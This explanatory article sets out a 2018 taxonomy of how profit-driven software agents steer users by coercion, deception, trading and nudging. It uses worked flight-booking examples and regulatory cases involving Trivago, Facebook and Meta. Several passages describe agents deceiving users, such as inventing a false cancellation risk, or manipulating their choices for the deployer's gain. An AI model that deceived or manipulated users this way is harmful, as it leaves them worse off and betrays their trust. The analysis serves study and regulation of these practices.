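# How software agents that profit from user behaviour influence users: coercion, deception, trading and nudging

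## Software agents that are paid by what users do

An intelligent software agent is a program that keeps a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve a goal, and updates the model with what it observes. The most familiar kind are recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products that a person sees. Games, fitness devices and shopping sites also use intelligent agents. For many of these agents, the environment that matters is the user. They reach their goals only if the user clicks, buys, exercises or stays, so part of their task is to influence what the user does.

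Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, started from this dependence and distinguished four ways an agent can steer a user: coercion, deception, trading and nudging. Their definition of the agent adapts the account of learning agents in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, adding the condition that the agent's reward depends on the user's actions. "Reward" here means a number that the program acts to increase, and implies no feeling. Burr and colleagues hold that such programs make decisions according to preferences and a representation of the world, but leave open whether the programs are moral agents.

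### The cycle of action and response

The agent chooses among the actions available to it, and the user responds. The response determines the reward for that action and provides information about what the user knows and prefers. The agent then updates its model and chooses again.

A video recommender chooses a few videos from a vast catalogue to show each user, based on data such as the user's location, the time of day and past viewing. The user can click on one of the videos or leave. A click counts as reward and changes the agent's estimate of what the user will click on next. According to YouTube, its system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, including watch and search histories, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys. Observing behaviour is often cheaper than asking users what they thought of a video, as Burr and colleagues note, and it does not interrupt them.

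The agent cannot do all of this learning in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that YouTube engineers described in 2019. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Each action is a choice of one video from roughly a million, and the recommender can observe the reward only by showing the video to a real user. Unlike a chess program, which can practise against a copy of itself, the recommender has no substitute for real users.

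A fitness tracker's action may be just a well-timed message. Burr and colleagues cite a tracker that monitors its wearer's activity to find the best moment to remind them of a bedtime they had agreed to earlier. A tracker that learns can time the next reminder based on whether the wearer went to bed.

A shopping assistant can vary which products it shows and their prices, layout, order and timing. A purchase brings in revenue, but a user who looks at three kettles and buys none still gives the agent some evidence of what they are willing to pay.

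### Whose goal the agent pursues

The deployer, meaning the company or person that runs the agent, chooses the agent's goal. The goal usually reflects the deployer's purposes, such as more revenue or a wider audience for a political message. In the 2018 account, the designer selects the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and then keeps it fixed. Experience changes only the agent's beliefs about users, which improves its predictions.

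The user also has a goal, such as finding a piece of news or being entertained for an hour. The agent and user cooperate when their goals coincide, and compete to the extent that their goals diverge. A tracker that gets its wearer to bed on time serves both sides if the wearer wants more sleep. A shopping assistant that finds someone a suitable kettle also serves both, but their goals diverge if the deployer would earn more from a worse kettle.

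The same user behaviour can count for or against an agent, depending on its goal. Most recommenders lose when a user leaves. Burr and colleagues point out that search engines are an exception, because a user who leaves has probably found the right link, and one who lingers probably has not. Engineers often treat relevance to the user and clicks as the same goal when they describe a recommender, but Burr and colleagues warn that the two can differ.

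Working systems can combine several goals. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes an industrial system that generates personalised videos as well as recommending them. Its training maximises a score for user feedback, mainly clicks and conversions (purchases and similar actions). Video quality and the match with the user's interests are constraints, which only have to meet target thresholds.

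### Choosing by expected utility

To describe how an agent chooses, Burr and colleagues use the standard formula of decision theory. For each available action, take every outcome that might follow, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. Then choose the action with the highest total. In symbols:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

a* = the action a in A for which EU(a, sᵢ) is largest

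A is the option set, the actions open to the decision-maker. It must have at least two members for there to be a decision. The present state of the environment is sᵢ, and sⱼ is a possible next state. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability that action a leads from sᵢ to sⱼ, and these probabilities make up the decision-maker's beliefs. U(a, sⱼ) is the utility of the outcome, a number for how well it serves the decision-maker's own goals. The second line is the search for the best option, a*. Utility in this sense does not depend on any particular ethical theory, and the goals it is based on may or may not be good for anyone.

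Suppose a shopping assistant can put one of two kettles at the top of a page. The plain one earns the deployer £2 per sale, and the user will buy it with probability 0.30 if it appears there. The expensive one earns £9 and sells with probability 0.10. If the user buys nothing, the deployer earns nothing, so the expected utilities are £0.60 and £0.90, and the agent shows the expensive kettle, although fewer users would buy it. If the deployer's margin on the plain kettle rises to £4, its expected utility becomes £1.20 and the agent shows that one instead, even though users' tastes have not changed.

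The user's decision has the same form. Their option set might be buying, looking further or leaving, and they have their own beliefs and utilities. The agent's action helps create the situation in which they decide, and the four types of influence differ in which part of the user's calculation they affect.

Large platforms build systems that resemble the formula quite closely. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, describe a two-part system at YouTube. One large model predicts how a user would respond to a piece of content, with separate probabilities for a click, a save or a dismissal. A decision policy then uses these predictions to choose an action, such as sending or withholding a notification, to maximise a reward.

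The two ingredients are easier to see on X, formerly Twitter. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used code that the company released in 2025 to trace how a post reaches a user's feed. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each. A weighted sum of those predictions is the post's base score. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) studied the 2023 version and separate P from U in much the same way. They treat the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In that version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

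A reader can both like a post and reply to it, so the probabilities in this score need not add up to one. They do in the textbook formula, where only one outcome can occur. The weighted sum is still an expected utility if the value of several reactions together is the sum of their separate values.

The deployer sets the system's goal through the ranking weights, which outsiders cannot always read. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of zero because X sets the real values elsewhere. The code therefore showed which reactions the system predicts, but not which ones it rewards. X published weights in August 2026, and the weight for replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. Even a cut of that size may have little effect on what people see. When Li and Gao applied the new weights in their simulation of the 2023 system, the order of posts barely changed (a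 rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order).

### Bounded rationality

No one could follow the formula exactly. A decision-maker would need to know every available action, foresee what might follow from each, and finish the calculation in time to act. Burr and colleagues therefore build on bounded rationality, an idea from a 1956 paper by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. It holds that real decision-makers have limited information, memory and computing power, so they rely on heuristics, shortcuts that usually give a good enough choice with little effort. A heuristic tends to work in the setting that shaped it and can fail badly outside it.

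People choose a video by looking at the top row or picking something a friend has mentioned, not by comparing a million videos. Recommenders are popular in large part because they shorten a search that users could never complete alone.

Programs face similar limits. Google's advertising system has to weigh what each advertiser would pay for a click against the chance that this particular user will click, in the milliseconds a page takes to load. X's 2023 system assembled about 1,500 candidate posts, narrowed them down with a simple statistical model, and ran its best model, a large neural network, only on the posts that remained.

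Many learning agents estimate from experience how much reward an action tends to bring, and act on that estimate without listing the possible outcomes. A simple version is the A/B test, which shows different designs to different groups of users and compares the results. Google used one to choose among 41 shades of blue for its links. Bandit algorithms make similar comparisons continuously, favouring the options that have earned most so far while still trying others. Either process can produce a rule that nobody designed but that is highly effective on users, and the designers may find it hard to explain why it works.

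The formula thus idealises both parties. This matters little for distinguishing kinds of influence, because one can ask whether an agent changed a user's options, beliefs or payoffs even if the user never applied the formula. The heuristics people use instead need more attention because they can be exploited. Someone who knows which heuristics a person relies on can often predict their mistakes, and an agent that tests thousands of variations can come to exploit a heuristic without any explicit knowledge of it.

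### Where the framework came from

All three authors worked at the University of Bristol, Burr and Cristianini in computer science and Ladyman in philosophy. The paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, with support from ThinkBIG, a data science project that Cristianini led with a grant from the European Research Council. The project aimed to study new methods together with their applications and their consequences for society. It brought in philosophers on questions including persuasion, psychometrics (the measurement of psychological traits) and social regulation, according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's portal for research results.

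The idea that computers could persuade people was older. B. J. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology: Using Computers to Change What We Think and Do* came out in 2003. Burr and colleagues follow the field of persuasive technology in using "persuasion" only for influence without coercion or deception, but they emphasise programs that learn and so can change their methods of persuasion from one user to the next.

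The paper's stated purpose was to clear up confusion about learning agents, which people already dealt with every day, often without realising it. Debate about these agents mixed together addiction, political polarisation, privacy and consumer protection. The paper was meant to give researchers and policymakers a common vocabulary, on the view that different kinds of influence call for different kinds of attention. It takes no position on how much use of such agents is right. It offers a set of distinctions and a review of other people's findings rather than a new experiment, so its worth depends on how well the distinctions sort real cases.

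One of its premises is out of date. The 2018 paper stated that people could not converse with these agents in spoken language and had to make themselves understood through clicks and other behavioural signals. A user can now tell a chatbot in plain words what they are looking for, and the chatbot can answer with reasons, flattery or a sales pitch.

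## How the four types change a user's choice

Burr and colleagues summarise their taxonomy in a small box headed by the expected-utility formula. The possible influences form a tree:

- Effects on a single choice (first-order effects)
  - Coercion, such as a promotional video that the user cannot skip
  - Deception, such as clickbait, a link with a misleading description
  - Persuasion, meaning influence without coercion or deception
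    - Trading, such as recommending the best deal
    - Nudging, which exploits the user's heuristics and biases
- Lasting effects on the user (second-order effects)
  - Changes in utility, such as behavioural addiction
  - Changes in beliefs

In the upper branch, the user is assumed to stay the same, although the agent may learn and adapt. The lower branch covers changes in the user that last beyond the visit. Persuasion is a residual category that contains only trading and nudging. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which most people would associate first with a good argument.

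### Which part of the calculation changes

An agent can interfere with the user's option set A, beliefs P, utilities U, or search for the best option.

Coercion changes A, the set of actions available to the user. Burr and colleagues define coercion as denying access to some actions or imposing conditions on them, such as requiring users to give personal data before a site shows them any content.

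Deception changes P, the user's estimate of which outcome will follow, but leaves the real payoffs unchanged. The 2018 paper describes it as a change in how the user assesses a payoff, so that they still act rationally "but on false premises".

Trading acts on U by making an option really worth more to the user, for instance with a discount. To do this, the agent needs some idea of what the user wants. A hotel site can ask whether location or price matters more, infer the answer from past behaviour, or rely on its designers' assumption that everyone prefers cheap rooms. The agent benefits the user as a means to its own gain, without adopting the user's goals.

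Nudging affects how the user searches, without changing the options, the facts or the prices. People compare only a few of the available options, so the agent can influence which ones they compare.

The types do not match the symbols perfectly. A recommender that finds a user something they would never have found alone is trading, but it does not change any payoff. It in effect adds an option, so trading can also change the set of options, which coercion reduces.

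Other classifications of influence draw similar distinctions. Kamenica (2019) starts from the economist's premise that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour. One can therefore influence people by offering incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, or informing them. Kamenica counts both payments and threats of violence as incentives, whereas the 2018 framework classes payments as trading and threats as coercion.

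A more similar classification comes from research on dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make, for the deployer's benefit. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compared 19 definitions from academic papers, laws and regulators' reports and found that they varied widely. It grouped the designs under two themes, modifying the user's set of choices and manipulating the flow of information. The first theme includes both designs that eliminate an option and designs that hide it behind several clicks. The 2018 framework separates these, treating elimination as coercion and hiding as usually nudging. The difference matters to users because they can still find a hidden option by looking for it.

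### A worked example with two flights

Suppose a booking agent can sell a user either of two flights. It earns a commission of £40 on flight B and nothing on flight A. After the fare, flight A is worth £200 to the user and flight B is worth £100. Leaving the site, perhaps to take a train, is worth £50. A user who knows the facts and chooses freely takes flight A, and the agent earns nothing.

The agent could use coercion and refuse to sell A. The user then chooses B, worth 100 to them, over leaving, worth 50. This leaves them 100 worse off than buying A would have and earns the agent 40. The user has made no mistake, because B is their best remaining option. Refusing to sell A works only while the user prefers B to leaving. If a rival site also sold A, leaving would be worth more than 100 and the agent would lose the sale. Alternatively, the agent could keep selling A but attach a condition,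 such as a long form or a demand for personal data. The user would switch to B only if the condition reduced A's value to them by more than 100.

In deception, the agent keeps both flights on sale but displays a false warning that A has a 60% chance of cancellation. A cancelled flight is worth 0, so A now appears to be worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 0 = 80. The user takes B, believing they have gained 20 when they have lost 100. The stated risk has to be above 50% to make B look better, since at 50% the two flights would seem equally good. The agent could instead exaggerate B's merits, as clickbait does, but the user would find out on boarding, whereas they may never check whether A took off.

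An agent can nudge users towards B by preselecting it and leaving A one click away, accurately described and at the same price. Suppose 60% of users accept B without looking further, while the other 40% compare the flights and take A. Users then average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140, and the agent averages 0.6 × 40 = 24. Only the users who accept B lose out, by 100 each. If the agent had preselected A, every user would have ended up with 200. Burr and colleagues stress that a nudge can raise or lower the user's utility, but in this example the agent earns nothing by preselecting A.

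There is good evidence that the order of a list affects a user's search but not the rest of the decision. *The Power of Rankings* uses a field experiment at the travel site Expedia that varied the ranking of the results. Position affected which products people looked at, but not which of those they bought. The average effect of a position was worth $1.92, less than earlier estimates made without experimental variation. The study concludes that rankings reduce the effort of searching and do not change what consumers expect or value. This supports placing nudges at the search step. However, the effort of searching would influence even a person with no biases, who sensibly stops when another page is not worth viewing. Nudging through heuristics therefore has to include the exploitation of reasonable shortcuts.

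The remaining option is trading, in which the agent offers a discount to move an informed user from A to B. The discount must exceed 100 to make B worth more than 200 to the user. The agent's commission is only 40, so it would lose money on the trade. If the commission were 130, any discount between 100 and 130 would leave both better off. For example, a discount of 110 would give the user 210 and the agent 20.

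The general condition is that the commission must exceed the gap between the two flights:

commission on B > U(A) − U(B)

With a commission of 40, the user and the agent together gain 140 from B and 200 from A, so a switch to B reduces their combined gain by 60 and no discount can compensate both of them. With a commission of 130, their combined gain from B is 230, which leaves 30 more than A to divide between them. The agent can profit from coercion, deception and nudging even when the switch reduces the combined gain, because the user does not have to come out ahead.

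The agent could also charge for A. If it charges 20 for finding the flight, the user keeps 180 and the agent earns 20, so both do better than if the user had left. Whether this is a trade depends on the baseline, the situation with which the user's outcome is compared. A user who would otherwise have left without finding A gains by paying the fee, but if they could already book A free of charge, the fee adds a condition to an option they had and they lose 20. Leaving is such a low baseline that even refusing to sell A would count as a trade, since the user gets 100 instead of 50 and the agent gets 40 instead of nothing.

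### When trading does not pay

An agent that cannot profit by trading has a motive to use the other three types. With the commission at 40, a discount on B can only lose money, while preselecting B earns 24 and either lying about A or withholding it earns 40. The deployer only has to reward the agent for commission and leave those actions open to it, even if nobody wishes the user harm.

An agent that can trade at a profit may still earn more by other means. At a commission of 130, the agent keeps less than 30 from any discount that works. Preselecting B would bring in 78 on average, and lying or withholding would bring in the full 130. Trading would earn more than these only if they had consequences beyond the single booking, such as fines, lost repeat business or a deployer who forbids the practice. With a discount of 110, the agent keeps 20, so lying would have to bring costs of more than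 110 per user before trading paid better.

How the deployer gets paid can matter more. In the example with the commission of 40, suppose the agent can charge any fee for booking A. The user will pay up to 100 before B becomes the better choice. A fee of 60 leaves the user with 140 and earns the agent more than withholding A would, so the agent has no reason to steer anyone towards B. The fee is still a trade only if the user could not have booked A without it, and a rival that charges less would undercut it.

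Economic theory gives some support to the idea that payment comes last. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) models a sender who can influence a receiver by paying them and by choosing what information to disclose. In one example, a manager gains 2.5 if an employee picks the manager's favourite project, which has only a one-in-six chance of suiting the employee. Left alone, the employee picks the other project. The manager's best policy without payments is to reveal, three times in four, that the other project suits the employee better, and otherwise to stay silent. Silence raises the employee's estimate that the favourite is a good fit to two in three, which is just enough to make them choose it. The manager gains 0.625 on average. If the manager instead stays silent half the time and offers a payment of 1 when silent, the average gain after the payment rises to 0.75.

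Information and payment work together in that single encounter. When the two parties meet twice, Luo finds that the sender pays in the first round only after promising full information in the second, which leaves it no more information to offer as an incentive. The model shows payment as a last resort for a party that has a cheaper way to influence someone. It does not prove that agents will deceive, because its receiver is fully rational and knows the sender's disclosure policy, so withholding information creates no false belief and exploits no bias. When the sender does pay, it pays just enough to make the receiver indifferent between the sender's choice and their own. In the flight example, likewise, a discount of 101 would be enough.

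Trivago, a hotel comparison site, had a motive in Australia much like the booking agent's. In the Federal Court judgment *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, Moshinsky (2022) describes how Trivago showed one price for each hotel in green, in a large font with space around it. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and its algorithm gave significant weight to who paid most when it chose which offer to highlight. The highlighted offer was more expensive than an available alternative in 66.8% of listings, according to *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, an announcement by the ACCC, the regulator that brought the case. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported from the judgment that nearly 93% of clicks went to highlighted offers.

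That is well above the 60% assumed for the flights, though the two figures measure different things. Some people who clicked on a highlighted offer had presumably compared prices first, and in about a third of listings no offer was cheaper than the highlighted one.

Between December 2016 and September 2019, Trivago earned about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and its users overpaid by about A$38 million. These figures do not show whether Trivago could have compensated its users and still made a profit, because clicks on the cheapest offers would have earned fees too. Only the extra income from the more expensive offers could have funded a discount.

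### Classifying a new case

The table sets out the flight example, with a commission of 40 unless it states otherwise.

| Type | What changes | In the example | User gets | Agent gets | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | Nothing | User takes A | 200 | 0 | – |
| Coercion | Option set (A) | Agent refuses to sell flight A | 100 | 40 | Leaving is worth more than 100 |
| Deception | Beliefs (P) | Agent invents a 60% cancellation risk | 100 | 40 | User puts the risk below 50% |
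| Nudging | Search for the best option | Agent preselects B | 140 on average | 24 on average | Users compare the flights anyway |
| Trading, by discount | Real payoffs (U) | Agent takes 110 off B, from a commission of 130 | 210 | 20 | Commission is 100 or less |
| Trading, by fee | Options the user can find | Agent charges 20 for finding A | 180 | 20 | User could already book A free |

A few questions will sort most new cases:

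1. What could the user have done, and on what terms, if the agent had not acted? This fixes the baseline.
2. Has the agent removed one of those options or attached a new condition to it? If so, it has used coercion.
3. Has the agent caused a false belief about the options or their results, and would the user have chosen differently if they had known the truth? If so, it has used deception.
4. Has the agent added an option or improved a payoff, so that both sides can expect to do better than at the baseline? If so, it has traded.
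5. Are the options, facts and payoffs unchanged, and would a user with time to examine everything have chosen differently? If so, the agent has nudged.

If all five answers are "no", the agent may simply have given the user a good reason, which the taxonomy does not treat as a separate type. More than one "yes" means the agent has combined types. Burr and colleagues mention "a coercive or deceptive nudge", but their definition of nudging excludes both coercion and deception, so the phrase makes sense only as a name for a mixture.

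Trivago's page combined three of the four types. It did not coerce users, because the cheaper offers stayed available behind a link marked "More deals". It traded with them to the extent that searching many booking sites at once was a real service. The large green price was a nudge. Trivago also deceived users by advertising that it made the best price easy to find, and by comparing the price of a standard room with a crossed-out higher price that was often for a luxury room. The court fined the company for misleading consumers.

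## Coercion by removing options or attaching conditions

Burr and colleagues count any condition on an option as coercion. They consider even a promotional video mildly coercive when the user was not looking for it and cannot skip it.

Strictly, the user still has a choice, since the framework counts leaving as an option, but the agent has removed the option of seeing the content straight away. Suppose an article is worth 10 to the user, having to watch the video first reduces that value by 2, and going elsewhere is worth 5. The user watches and ends up with 8 instead of 10. If the video reduced the value by more than 5, they would leave. Demanding personal data in return for access works the same way, except that users find it harder to judge how much they are giving up, because they rarely know what the company will do with the data.

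A definition this broad covers most of commerce. A cinema, for example, lets people see a film only if they buy a ticket. Either cinemas coerce their customers, or coercion requires something more. Philosophers have looked for this further requirement in the difference between a threat and an offer.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* analyses coercion mainly in terms of threats. Roughly, one person coerces another by threatening a consequence that makes an action much less attractive, in order to stop the other from taking it, and succeeds at least partly because the other wants to avoid that consequence. Offers also attach consequences to actions, but Nozick distinguished them from threats by comparing an action's results under the proposal with its results in the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes the results worse, and an offer makes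 them better.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with, not on its wording, since a robber can "offer" to spare a life in return for a wallet. Nozick saw that the baseline can be ambiguous. In his example, a master who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what is morally required, because the master should not be beating anyone. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines give different answers, the right one is whichever the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

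Software shows why the usual course of events is a poor baseline by itself for judging coercion. If a site stops letting people skip adverts, its regular users are worse off than they expected to be. For people who join a year later, adverts they can't skip are part of the normal course of events. A deployer could therefore avoid being judged coercive by tightening its terms slowly.

Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that the baseline is moral. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. He compared two doctors who each demand $100 to treat a patient with the same illness. One is in private practice and charges a fair fee. The other works for a public health service whose doctors must treat people for free. Only the public doctor coerces the patient, because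 the patient is entitled to free treatment from that doctor.

By this test, the booking agent that refused to sell flight A coerced nobody, unless the user had a right to buy that flight from that site. The unskippable video is not coercive either, since few people would claim a right to free articles without adverts. Wertheimer's account fits ordinary judgments better than Burr and colleagues' 2018 definition does, but it requires knowing what people are owed before deciding whether anybody coerced them. The 2018 definition does not require this, and is best read as describing a mechanism, a change to the option set, which may or may not wrong the user.

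### When a condition is only a price

Some philosophers doubt that recommenders coerce people much. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, define coercion as removing meaningful options, or making offers a person cannot refuse, without interfering with how the person reasons about them. A Spotify listener can ignore a recommended song. A listener whose favourite niche genre is missing from the catalogue lacks a meaningful option, but Laitinen and Sahlgren see this as a shortage of cultural resources rather than disrespect for the listener's autonomy.

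The word "meaningful" is central to this definition because some restrictions matter more than others. Laitinen and Sahlgren draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor's comparison of limits on religious practice with red traffic lights. Both stop people from doing something, but only the limits on religion seriously threaten their autonomy. A short advert before a video is much more like a red light than a limit on religious practice.

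Laitinen and Sahlgren's conclusion is convincing for recommendations themselves, but Burr and colleagues' examples concern the conditions people must accept to get them. A listener who is free to ignore every suggested song may still have to sit through adverts between songs, or hand over data to open an account. These conditions can matter a great deal when people feel they cannot do without the service.

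How much a deployer can demand depends on what else the user could do. A user who knows the terms will accept a condition as long as

cost of the condition < U(service) − U(leaving)

If a social network is worth 100 to someone and a rival network is worth 90, the first network can impose a condition, such as viewing a few adverts, that reduces its value to the user by up to 10 before they switch. If all the user's friends are on the first network, so that leaving is worth only 20, the condition can reduce its value by up to 80, although the service has not improved. The user still gains from accepting, even if the deal is very one-sided.

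When a service has a close rival, a condition on using it looks like an ordinary term of trade, which competition keeps in check. That check disappears when the provider has market power and users find it hard to leave. Wertheimer's second requirement for coercion, that the user has no reasonable alternative, is then much easier to meet. On his view this is not enough for coercion, because a private doctor who charges a fee does not coerce a patient who has nowhere else to go. Whether the condition is coercive then depends on what the user was entitled to, which European law partly answers for personal data.

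### The German case against Facebook

The 2018 paper by Burr and colleagues left open whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data, which the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was investigating. According to the paper, regulators considered whether using the fear of social isolation was a form of extortion, or whether the data collection was simply part of the terms, which users were free to reject.

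The Bundeskartellamt reached its decision on Facebook in February 2019. Its *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) explains that, until then, people could use Facebook only if they let the company collect data about them from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps, and link that data to their accounts. Anyone who objected had to do without the network. In a statement quoted by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that a choice made in "such a difficult situation" was not voluntary consent.

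The authority based its decision on abuse of a dominant position, not extortion. It allowed Facebook to combine the data only with users' separate consent, and barred the company from making that consent a condition of using the network.

Facebook (now Meta) appealed, and in 2021 a court in Düsseldorf referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, including whether people can freely consent to a dominant network's use of their data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. A clear imbalance of power between the person and the company counts against consent being free, as does making a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need.

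The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (4 July 2023) that a company's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether its users validly consented to data processing, but does not by itself make their consent invalid. Users of a dominant network may be unable to refuse without detriment, and dominance helps a company impose conditions that the service does not require. The company must prove that consent was free. Users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the network, so the company must offer those who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing. The Court also thought it appropriate for users to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook.

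This reasoning resembles Wertheimer's. The GDPR entitles people to refuse, and dominance affects whether they have a reasonable alternative. But the phrase about a fee left the baseline uncertain. A right to refuse is worth less if people have to pay to use it, and the Court did not say when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate.

The German courts never had to apply the ruling. While the appeal was pending, Meta negotiated changes with the authority. Users can now choose whether to link their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and can keep data from outside websites separate from their Facebook data. They can also now use their Facebook login on other sites without agreeing to the rest of the data sharing. In October 2024 Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 decision final. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case, partly because other authorities now had suitable powers, but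 it did not declare that every concern had been resolved.

### Pay or consent

By then the dispute had moved on to the fee. In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between consenting to the use of their data for personalised advertising and paying for a version without adverts, which at first cost €9.99 a month on the web.

Whether the subscription counts as an offer depends on the baseline. It was an offer compared with the years when people who objected to the tracking could only leave, because it gave them another option. But if they were entitled to refuse tracking without any loss, it charged them for something that was already their right, as the public doctor did. The fee also limits what can be inferred from consent. Someone who would pay up to €5 a month to avoid tracking will accept it when the alternative costs €9.99. Their consent shows only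 that avoiding tracking is worth less to them than the fee, and they may still mind it quite a lot.

Data protection authorities in the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, when a "consent or pay" model could produce valid consent. Their request mentioned the risk of coercion and duress, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), as quoted by the law firm Hunton, the EDPB answered that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users can only agree to behavioural advertising or pay.

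In a correction issued in October, the EDPB (2024) named two concerns. A company may narrow people's choices by not offering a free version without behavioural advertising, or it may charge a fee so high that it inhibits free choice. These match the two parts of the 2018 definition of coercion, removing an option and attaching a condition to one.

The opinion interpreted the GDPR, but the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms known as gatekeepers, is more specific. It requires gatekeepers to get consent before combining people's data across their services, and to offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission decided that neither of Meta's two options was such an alternative, and fined the company €200 million (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The decision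 covered the period from March 2024, when the obligations took effect, to November 2024, when Meta changed its model.

Meta's *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) announced an appeal and argued that the Court's 2023 ruling had already accepted a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised adverts. The Court accepted that an alternative might carry a fee, but it did not approve any particular subscription, and it was interpreting the GDPR before the DMA's obligations applied to Meta. Meta has a stronger argument that its model cannot be unlawful merely because it charges for the alternative.

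In November 2024 Meta added a third option, a free version with less personalised adverts and with breaks that interrupt browsing to show them. The legal scholar Barczentewicz notes in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the Commission still thought Meta might be breaking the law. He also criticises the Commission for being willing to disregard gatekeepers' compliance costs. In December 2025 Meta agreed to present the choice differently. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) says that from January 2026 users would have an effective choice between sharing all their data and sharing less, and that the Commission would then collect evidence on how the new model worked.

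European consumer groups were not satisfied. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), a report by their umbrella organisation, which had filed complaints against the earlier versions, found several faults in the January design. They belong to different types of influence:

- The breaks make the less personalised version worse to use. This attaches a condition to refusing, so it is coercion in the 2018 sense.
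- Meta first asks users whether they want adverts at all, and only those who say yes come to the choice about data. The more personalised option is also likely to be preselected. Both are nudges.
- Meta describes the version with adverts as "free of charge", which BEUC considers misleading. That would be deception.

The breaks are the hardest of these to judge. BEUC argues that showing adverts with less data does not require any interruptions, which is technically true. But such adverts probably earn less, and the breaks may be a way to recover some of the difference. The legal question is whether a version can be "equivalent" if users have to give up time to use it, which is the cinema-ticket question again.

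On 9 December 2026, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld a ban that the EDPB had ordered in 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The ban prevents Meta from justifying behavioural advertising by its contract with users or by its own legitimate interests. The court found that personalised adverts were not objectively indispensable to Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta had not shown that less intrusive means would fail. Meta can still appeal on points of law. The court did not decide whether consent under any version of pay or consent is free, but Meta's advertising model now depends on the answer because Meta can no longer use the other two justifications.

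### Aggressive practices in consumer law

Data protection law asks whether consent was free. Consumer law can reach similar conduct by asking whether a trader applied improper pressure. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is aggressive if it meets three conditions:

1. The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence.
2. This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to.
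3. As a result the consumer takes, or is likely to take, a decision about a purchase or contract that they would not have taken otherwise.

The directive mentions physical force as one kind of coercion, but defines neither coercion nor harassment. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider, among other things, the timing and persistence of the pressure, any threatening language, and onerous or disproportionate barriers the trader puts in the way of consumers who want to end a contract or switch to a competitor.

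An unskippable advert would hardly ever count as an aggressive practice, since it does not significantly impair anybody's freedom. A dominant network's terms might, because undue influence requires only power and pressure. Italy's competition authority made this argument against Facebook in 2018. It found that the company had preselected the widest sharing of data with other websites and apps, and had discouraged users from changing the setting by telling them what functions they would lose. An administrative court in Rome annulled the finding of an aggressive practice in 2020, partly because users had to take further steps before any data moved, and Italy's highest administrative court upheld the annulment in 2021. The case suggests that a preselected setting with warnings is a weak basis for claiming pressure when users can still refuse.

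### Amazon Prime and the way out

The largest American case of this kind centred on barriers to leaving Amazon Prime, a subscription that renews automatically and includes faster delivery and other benefits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it hard for them to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds (FTC, 2025).

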